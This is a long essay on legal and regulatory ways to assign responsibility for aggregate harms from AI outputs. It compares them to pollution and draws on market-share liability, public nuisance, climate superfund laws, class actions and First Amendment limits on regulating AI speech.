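The philosopher Shelly Kagan answers that some turns must make a noticeable difference, because the victim goes from comfort to agony, so each torturer risks causing such a difference. This reasoning works well for a referendum. Suppose each surplus yes answer has a one in a hundred chance of switching a vote, and every margin up to 500,000 either way is equally likely. One surplus answer then has about a one in 50 million chance of changing the result, and two million together have about a 4% chance. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replies that pain may have no sharp thresholds, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, and in that case there might be no risk to calculate.

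One developer's model can produce millions of outputs, so the harm they cause together comes from a single firm even if each output does very little. The difficulty of assigning liability for tiny contributions applies mainly to users, and to harms that several models cause together.

### Dividing damages by market share

Courts have sometimes relaxed the but-for test when the plaintiff could not meet it. The best-known example is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell said she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. The cancers it could cause took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then nobody could tell which company's pills Sindell's mother had taken.

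The court ruled that Sindell's case could proceed if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would then pay in proportion to its sales, unless it proved it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

Suppose customers sue three developers whose shopping assistants unlawfully favour expensive products. Over 100 million purchases, the bias costs customers $10 million.

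| Developer | Purchases | Bill by market share | Average overcharge | Damage caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | $5m | 4 cents | $2m |
| B | 30 million | $3m | 10 cents | $3m |
| C | 20 million | $2m | 25 cents | $5m |

If the three models were equally biased, each developer would pay for exactly the damage it caused. Here A pays $3 million too much and C pays $3 million too little. C also has little reason to improve, because halving its overcharge would save customers $2.5 million but reduce C's bill by only $500,000.

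A court could correct this by weighting each developer's purchases by its average overcharge, but if it knew the overcharges, it could hold each developer liable for its own damage without using market shares. The DES cases did not raise this problem because the companies' pills were chemically the same.

The dissenting judges in *Sindell* objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. They also objected that the majority had not defined a substantial share. In 1985, the Supreme Court of California decided that 10% of national sales was not enough to count as one.

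The *Sindell* majority also rejected a broader theory under which every manufacturer could owe damages for the whole industry's products. That theory came from a case about six makers of blasting caps, and the court thought it unsuitable for 200 drug companies. This objection is weaker for AI assistants because few companies develop them. But the court also held that companies do not act together merely because they copy one another's methods. Developers who trained similar models on similar data could rely on that ruling if someone sued them over convergence.

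Market share can substitute for proof of whose product caused an injury only if the plaintiff can show that this kind of product caused it. Sindell had a medical diagnosis and a drug linked to it, but someone who believes that AI has made public writing duller has no comparable evidence of the injury or its cause.

### Paying for a probability

Sometimes plaintiffs know which firm was at fault but not which of them it harmed. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, imagines a brokerage whose chatbot favours products that earn the firm more. An unbiased chatbot would have recommended these products to 4,000 customers, but the biased one recommends them to 5,000. Because its advice varies from one conversation to the next, nobody can identify the extra 1,000.

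Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. For each of the 5,000 customers, the probability that the chatbot caused the loss is only 20%, so all of their claims could fail. If the chatbot had instead steered an extra 6,000 customers towards these products, the probability would be 60%. All 10,000 might then recover in full, including the 4,000 who would have received the same advice anyway. The rule therefore makes the firm pay too little in the first case and too much in the second.

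Wilf-Townsend applies a remedy that the law professor David Rosenberg proposed for cases about toxic chemicals. The court would calculate the damages for the 1,000 misdirected customers and divide them equally among all 5,000. If each misdirected customer lost $500, the brokerage would owe $500,000, and each of the 5,000 would receive $100. No misdirected customer would be fully compensated, and most of the money would go to people who lost nothing, but the firm would pay for the damage it did.

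American judges have been reluctant to adopt this approach on their own. Britain's highest court adopted something similar in *Barker v Corus* (2006), a case about workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. The court made each employer pay only for its share of the risk. Workers therefore lost part of their compensation if one of the employers had gone bankrupt, and within months Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma, the cancer at issue.

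### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to use a road. Governments usually bring these cases, so there is no need to find one badly injured person. Nuisance law has long accepted that small contributions can add up to a wrong. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about a blocked passage, a judge said that one wheelbarrow left on a path might inconvenience nobody, but a hundred would obstruct it, and that none of the owners could defend themselves by saying their own barrow did no harm.

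In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable under public nuisance law for having promoted lead paint decades earlier for use in homes. The court did not require proof of whose paint was on which wall, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million. Other courts have applied nuisance law more narrowly. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of prescription opioids.

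The planning office is probably the best AI case for this theory, because a flood of objections can obstruct a public service much as the barrows obstruct a path. But residents are entitled to object, and a court might hesitate to call their objections a nuisance. Convergence fits the theory less well, because courts recognise public rights to clean water and passable roads but no public right to varied writing.

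### Charging oil companies for past emissions

The most ambitious attempt so far to make companies pay for a harm with countless contributors concerns climate change. The geographer Richard Heede used production records to trace 63% of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin ran a climate model with and without each company's emissions, then estimated how the temperature difference affected extreme heat and incomes. By their calculation, emissions linked to Chevron cost the world economy between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020.

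These estimates count emissions from the fuel a company sold, although its customers burned most of it. Lawmakers would similarly have to choose whether to attribute AI harms to developers or users. But emissions are easier to divide than AI's effects, because a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever sold the fuel.

Vermont passed the first law of this kind in May 2024. According to NRDC's *Judge Hears Arguments in First Court Challenge to Climate Superfund Law*, it makes large fossil fuel companies pay part of the state's costs of adapting to climate change, for their production and refining between 1995 and 2024. Liability is strict, so the state doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the law applies only to companies responsible for more than a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases.

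New York followed in December 2024 with a plan to collect $75 billion over 25 years. *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026) explains that the state would work out each company's share from its emissions worldwide since 2000. A company with 4% of the liable companies' combined emissions would owe about $3 billion. The money would pay for projects such as flood protection and better drainage.

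Federal judges have since blocked New York's law twice. On 31 August 2026, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled that the law would in effect regulate emissions beyond the state's borders, which the federal Clean Air Act does not allow. Drugmand (2026) reports in *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* that she relied on a 2021 appeals ruling against New York City, which had sued oil companies for damages. Sannes saw "very little daylight" between that lawsuit and the new law. She also found that charging foreign producers would intrude on foreign policy.

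On 23 September, a second judge agreed on both grounds and permanently barred enforcement (Jones, 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). New York has appealed both rulings. A similar challenge to Vermont's law was still pending in September. The 2021 decision also applies in Vermont, because the same federal appeals court covers both states.

The Supreme Court could settle much of this in a case from Boulder, Colorado, where the city and county sued Suncor and ExxonMobil under ordinary state law. At the hearing on 5 October 2026, some justices seemed sceptical of the companies' broadest arguments (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). A decision may not come until spring and could invalidate every state's attempt to recover climate costs (Winters, 2026, *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*).

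The judges in these cases objected to a state charging the companies. None found that the companies' shares were impossible to calculate. Rothschild (2026) argues that states can still design such laws to respect earlier rulings, while White (2022) prefers a federal statute on the grounds that lawsuits are an inequitable way to pay for adaptation.

### An AI superfund

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes a similar law for AI. It would charge developers, and large companies that adopt AI hastily, for part of what governments spend dealing with the consequences. One example is a rise in cyberattacks to which AI contributes. Another is unemployment caused by AI, where the employers most responsible would help pay for retraining and family support. The second is closer to an aggregate harm, since each employer's decision to automate could be reasonable by itself.

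Frazier thinks dividing liability may be easier than people expect, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had produced 45 large general-purpose models between them, some with more than 100 million monthly users. But the number of models a firm has released is a poor measure of damage. User numbers are better, though they would still leave developer C in the shopping example paying too little. Frazier acknowledges that fair and accurate division is "a big if".

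Congestion may be the best candidate, because councils know how much they spend on staff. Suppose they spend $50 million on extra planning officials, and population studies attribute 60% of the increase in work to AI. AI developers would owe $30 million, which a state could divide among them in proportion to the number of objections each developer's assistant helped write. Researchers could estimate the 60% from an outage or natural experiment, but developers could dispute the estimate in court.

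An AI superfund might also avoid part of New York's legal problem, because Congress has passed no AI law comparable to the Clean Air Act. Charges on foreign developers could still conflict with federal control of foreign policy. In a policy brief, Frazier (2026) favours developing technology first and then addressing proven harms. A superfund fits that approach, but a harm that builds up unnoticed may be proven late.

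### Suing together

Customers who each lost a few dollars will not sue one at a time, especially if they need experts to examine an algorithm. A class action lets them bring a single case on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court first has to decide whether their claims have enough in common.

Wilf-Townsend argues that AI pushes this decision in both directions. When many people use one model to make decisions, the resulting claims become more alike. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, because the company had left those decisions to thousands of managers. If one algorithm had made the decisions, the women could have tested it and pointed to the same fault in every case. Tenants have also sued over RealPage, whose software recommends rents for tens of millions of homes. The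 landlords reply that they were free to reject its recommendations, which would make each rent a separate decision.

Personalisation makes claims less alike. If the brokerage case depended on exactly what the chatbot told each customer, a court might refuse to hear the claims together. Wilf-Townsend suggests lawmakers could avoid this by basing liability on something the developer does once for everyone, such as training or releasing the model.

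*Mobley v. Workday* has tested the argument about shared models. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's hiring software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Workday argued that the applicants and employers differed too much, but the judge thought the central question, whether Workday's system disadvantaged older people, was the same for all the applicants. The ruling was preliminary, and the judge applied a more lenient test than a class action would require and did not find that Workday had discriminated.

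The copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* also fits the theory. In 2025 a judge certified a class of authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The downloading raised much the same question for every book, whereas claims about what the model later wrote might have needed separate examination. But each download was a potential wrong by itself, so the case did not involve an aggregate harm. Chang argues that most copyright classes seeking compensation for actual losses cannot meet the Supreme Court's requirements on common issues and standing.

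The hardest case is a group in which no member has a valid claim. Wilf-Townsend imagines writers who each published one unsuccessful book, which a developer unlawfully used for training. Removing all the books would ruin the model, but removing any one would change neither the model's quality nor the developer's profits, so no writer can show that the developer profited from their book. US law has no general rule that lets such a group win. Courts could perhaps stretch the law on unjust profits, but otherwise a legislature would have to create a new kind of claim.

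### When a lawsuit can do more than a regulator

Liability is most useful when a model causes an identifiable group to lose money or opportunities in a way the law already prohibits. The brokerage, shopping and hiring cases could all fit this description. A regulator's fine usually goes to the government, whereas damages can go to the people who lost out. Lou (2026) argues in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* that settlements also provide evidence of what a licence to use copyrighted work for training is worth.

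Private lawsuits can also proceed when officials are unwilling or too busy to act. Wilf-Townsend adds that victims often know more than the government about what happened to them. That advantage is smaller for aggregate harms, because victims would need published audits to discover that they had a claim. New York City's hiring audits could serve this purpose if they were more complete.

But lawsuits are slow. In 1971, US regulators told companies to stop marketing DES for preventing miscarriages, and nine years later the California court was still deciding whether Sindell could have a trial. An auditor, by contrast, could test a new model for bias before anyone used it. For convergence and small political leans, even a quick lawsuit would probably add little, because there is no agreed injury to compensate and no legal duty to enforce. The threat of damages could also make things worse, because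 a developer that feared being sued over a half-point lean might stop its assistant from answering political questions at all.

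## Does the pollution comparison hold when the emission is speech?

When an assistant stops answering political questions, people lose information, whereas nobody needs the waste that a factory stops releasing into a river. The comparison with pollution is useful only if it holds despite differences like this. At its best, it explains how reasonable acts can add up to damage that nobody compensates for, and why individual lawsuits do little to stop it.

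### From smokestacks to personal data

Lawyers applied the comparison to personal data long before generative AI. Hirsch's *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006) likened the information economy's effect on privacy to smokestack pollution, because companies profited from collecting information while the harm fell on the people it described. Froomkin's *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution* (2015) proposed that anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces should first publish an impact statement, like the ones US law requires for major federal projects.

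In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) shifted attention from the people whose data companies collect to everyone else. One example is the fitness app Strava, which published a map of its users' workouts. A single jog revealed little, but clusters of jogs in places such as the Sahara pointed to secret US military sites. The map threatened national security more than any jogger's privacy, and the threat arose only in aggregate. Similarly, voters whom a campaign swayed with Facebook data might be content with their vote, while the harm fell on everyone affected by the result.

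Ben-Shahar argues that people can worry about data collection and still hand over their own data because much of the harm falls on others. Private contracts and lawsuits deal poorly with such harm, so he would adapt caps, taxes and liability rules from environmental law.

A 2026 essay, *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, adds the problem that the public may learn of harms late. Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are long-lasting synthetic compounds found in products such as raincoats and food packaging. According to the essay, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed around 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, but the company suppressed the evidence and public research took decades to catch up. AI developers also hold much of the evidence about their products' effects.

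The essay warns that choosing an analogy for AI also means taking a side on who should control it. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons usually want a few cleared experts in control, while those who compare it to electricity want governments to build infrastructure and avoid holding back innovation. The pollution comparison favours a regulator with power over emissions. *Big Data Is Not Big Oil* (Scholz 2019) suggests testing such analogies by asking whether the two things share enough properties to justify similar rules.

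### The same text can help or harm

Nitrogen is the same substance in every river, but So and Long (2026) argue in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* that the value or harm of an AI text depends on who makes it, who engages with it and why. They therefore think it inadequate to treat AI text as pollution and filter it out with detection software. They also cite evidence that detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than 60% of texts by non-native English writers.

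The effect of a chemical also depends on where it is. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere but irritates lungs at street level. A sensor can show where the ozone is, but the text of an essay doesn't show whether it helped its reader or repeated what the reader had already seen many times. This is a serious problem for any rule on convergence or political influence. It matters much less for congestion, because a planning objection takes an official about five minutes to read regardless of its merit.

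### Useful emissions and manufactured demand

Kommers and colleagues argue that AI can supply things people want but nobody could afford to make. Suppose 50 people would each pay $1 for a video about the history of their village. Nobody will make the video if it costs $2,000, but somebody might if AI cuts the cost to $10. AI could therefore widen the range of subjects that videos cover, even if the videos themselves became more alike.

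They also compare slop to kitsch, the cheap popular art that the critic Clement Greenberg attacked in 1939. Greenberg's examples included Norman Rockwell, whose paintings now have their own museum.

In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that platforms partly manufacture the demand for this content by designing their products to keep people consuming. They also think kitsch is a poor comparison, because it gave large audiences the same things to enjoy and discuss, which a video made for one person doesn't. Kommers and colleagues' examples include a child who generates a video of their father dancing. Nishal and colleagues object that we can learn little from a private joke about content that people mass-produce to flood social media.

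They add that a flood of slop might affect collective behaviour even if no single item manipulates anyone, but they don't estimate how large this aggregate harm might be. Specialists whom Weedon and colleagues convened in March 2026 were still planning research into how significant slop's effects are.

The pollution comparison can hold even when a product is useful, since power stations and fertiliser are useful and still pollute. Economists would ask how a product affects people other than its buyers and sellers. Ben-Shahar points out that firms can often charge for the benefits of data while nobody pays for the harms, but accepts that the benefits may be much larger.

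AI answers can help bystanders as well as harm them. Someone who uses an assistant to understand a planning notice may explain it to the neighbours. If an average answer did other people 1 cent of harm and 3 cents of good, the ideal tax would be −2 cents, a 2-cent subsidy. Nobody has measured the actual harm or benefit. For nitrogen in a bay, regulators can safely assume that the benefit to bystanders is almost zero.

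### Does more exposure do more harm?

Environmental regulators often have to guess what a small dose does. According to the forever-chemicals essay, US radiation rules have long used a linear model with no threshold, in which every dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. The main alternative is a threshold model like the one Šucha describes, in which small doses do essentially no harm.

The choice matters just as much for persuasion. Suppose chatbots make a million slanted remarks, and either a million people hear one each or 10,000 people hear 100 each.

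| Assumed response | One remark each | 100 remarks each |
|---|---|---|
| Every remark has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a mind | About 100 people change their minds | About 100 |
| Nobody responds to fewer than ten remarks | None | Possibly many |
| Only the first remark can work, with a 1 in 10,000 chance | About 100 | About 1 |

A regulator who capped the total number of slanted remarks would be assuming, as in the first row, that more remarks do more harm. The evidence doesn't clearly support that. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, people who heard more covert persuasion did not shift further than those who heard less, although even the highest exposure was small. Parikh and colleagues warn that moderate chatbot use could help some people while heavy use hurts others. With congestion, by contrast, every arrival adds to the delay.

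The assumed relationship between dose and harm can also become a political decision presented as science. A 2025 executive order directed the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its linear model and adopt limits based on thresholds, without citing new evidence. The essay's remedy comes from a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report, which separated estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. For AI, one body could measure how much a lean changes opinion, and another could decide whether that change justifies a rule.

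### Variety and opinion have no natural level

Scientists can compare a polluted lake with similar lakes that people have hardly disturbed. Writing has no undisturbed level of variety, because printing, schools and broadcasting had already made language more uniform, which helped strangers understand one another. Texts from before ChatGPT can provide a baseline, but they don't show how varied writing ought to be.

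The right balance of opinion is even less clear. In the voting-age case, an assistant could favour each side half the time, match the public's 53–47 split, or give more space to the side with better evidence. Each policy has reasonable defenders. But for questions with a well-established answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism, treating both sides equally would mislead people.

River standards also involve a political choice about what the water is for. Once a state has made that choice, toxicologists can estimate how much of a chemical is safe for that use. No comparable science can determine the right share of yes-leaning answers. A regulator can avoid choosing a target by checking only for changes in the share. If an update raises an assistant's share from 50% to 55%, the developer should be able to explain why, whichever figure is better.

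### Readers can adapt

People have defences against a biased assistant that fish don't have against phosphorus. They can switch assistants, consult another source or discount what they read. Users in Velez and colleagues' experiment noticed something, since they rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased. If people knew that an assistant leaned one point towards yes, many could allow for it. Publishing the lean might therefore reduce its effect without limiting what the assistant may say.

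Switching works less well against convergence, because a competitor's assistant may offer the same ideas. It doesn't help an official who has to read every objection. Discounting can also hurt other people. So and Long argue that AI text is now so common and polished that the signs people once used to judge quality are no longer reliable. If editors respond by distrusting every fluent submission, careful writers will suffer too. So and Long want institutions to invest in people's ability to judge content, which would help even when nobody can tell how a text was made.

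### Are AI outputs protected speech?

The forever-chemicals essay concedes that limits on AI raise free-speech problems that limits on industrial chemicals don't. In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to regulate speech, but courts have not settled whether it covers what an AI model writes.

The first court to face the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech did not answer it. Character Technologies offered a companion chatbot, and a 14-year-old killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with it. When his family sued, the company invoked its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Lyons (2026), who thinks the Constitution protects many outputs,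 reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without resolving the question.

Another case concerns a shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The lawsuit was still in its early stages in July 2026, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

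The First Amendment can matter even if a chatbot has no rights. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, observed that people have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle no longer has any rights. Barthold also argued that developers express themselves when they decide how strongly a model should push back against its users. If courts accepted that argument, a legal limit on how often an assistant agrees with mistaken users would restrict the developer's speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that some design choices were expressive but many were not.

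Even rules against plainly harmful outputs can face free-speech challenges. In August 2026, Minnesota began enforcing a ban on AI tools that create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the ban restricts free speech. A district judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had delayed and had not shown irreparable harm. In October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). Neither court has finally decided whether the ban is constitutional.

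### Why a state target for opinion is dangerous

*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE in the Character Technologies case, warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems provide. The digital rights group EFF adds that the government could then ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

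A target for the balance of opinion could have a similar effect without any ban. Suppose a government wants the voting-age referendum to fail. It announces that only 45% of the public would have favoured the change without AI, sets that as the target, and fines developers whose assistants treat both sides equally. Since nobody can observe the baseline, no measurement could prove the government wrong. If a bad phosphorus limit leaves a lake dirtier, voters can punish the government at the next election, but a bad limit on opinion can influence the voters themselves.

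The US Supreme Court rejected this kind of aim in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws on how social media companies moderate posts. It sent the cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the analysis might differ if a company let an AI model decide what to remove, so the ruling may not protect every output.

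Some democracies regulate balance. British broadcasters must cover political controversies with "due impartiality", which they can achieve over a series of programmes taken as a whole, so the standard can apply to opinion in aggregate. But Ofcom, an independent regulator, applies it to licensed broadcasters and doesn't require a fixed share for each side.

The United States had a comparable rule, the fairness doctrine, until 1987. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because radio frequencies were scarce, but the Federal Communications Commission later concluded that it discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, despite the argument that a few owners controlled the press. A balance rule for AI assistants would probably fail in an American court, even though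 only a few companies provide them.

### Rules that avoid judging opinions

Requiring developers to publish facts is safer, but American courts treat compulsory disclosure as a regulation of speech too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

- Strict scrutiny requires a law narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive it.
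- The intermediate test for commercial speech requires a substantial interest and a law that goes no further than necessary.
- The easiest test covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and most of them pass.

xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data may show which test applies to AI. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but used the intermediate test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the appeals court to use a more relaxed test. That court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

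Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. In 2024 the same appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. In November 2026 the court let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy, but paused requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*).

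A US law requiring a developer to publish how many answers its assistant gives would therefore be legally safer than one requiring it to assess the assistant's effect on democracy, as the EU's Digital Services Act may. Requiring a figure for political lean would be harder to defend than requiring a usage count, because somebody has to judge which answers lean towards yes. A university could instead ask the assistant the questions itself and publish the results, which wouldn't force the developer to say anything.

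Noise is a better comparison for congestion than nitrogen is, because noise can be both pollution and speech. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court let New York City control the volume of concerts in Central Park by requiring performers to use the city's sound equipment and technician. That rule applied regardless of what the performers sang, and a limit on the number of submissions could likewise apply regardless of their content.

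Recent rulings also give some support to content-neutral design rules. An appeals court found that Florida's restrictions on "addictive" social media features for minors were probably content-neutral, a decision Goldman (2025) criticises in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*. In August 2026 a federal judge declined to block California's restrictions on personalised feeds (Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the court protected decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it.

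A variety standard, which would limit how often an assistant repeats itself, is a harder case. It favours no particular idea, but a regulator would have to sort answers by idea to apply it. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a rule about signs doesn't depend on content merely because an official must read the sign. That helps, but the rule concerned a sign's location, whereas a variety standard would push developers to change what their models say, so publishing repeat rates would be safer than limiting them.

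Taxes can also restrict speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that only the largest newspapers had to pay. A tax on text from only the largest AI developers could fail for a similar reason. A general tax on computing would be easier to defend.

Receiving institutions have the most freedom to act. The First Amendment restricts governments, so a private magazine or conference can refuse AI-written work or limit how much each person sends. An American council is part of the government, so it has to be more careful. Capping objections to a building but not letters of support would favour the builder. A fair cap would cover both and be no stricter than the backlog requires.

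### Which features carry over

Congestion resembles pollution most closely. Opinion drift, a gradual shift in public views, resembles it least.

| Feature of pollution | Convergence | Opinion drift | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small contributions combine | Yes, through similarity between outputs | Possible, but not demonstrated in everyday use | Yes |
| Costs fall on other people | Sometimes | Yes, if votes change | Yes |
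| Each unit has a similar effect | No, it depends on what else people read | No, it depends on the reader and topic | Roughly, for similar reading times |
| More exposure does more harm | Unknown | Unclear | Yes, steeply near capacity |
| Science can help set a safe level | Not yet | No | Yes, from reading capacity and the cost of delay |
| People cannot easily avoid it | Partly, because competitors' models are similar | Partly, because a small lean is hard to notice | Yes, if staff must read everything |
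| A government can limit it without judging ideas | Doubtful | No | Yes |
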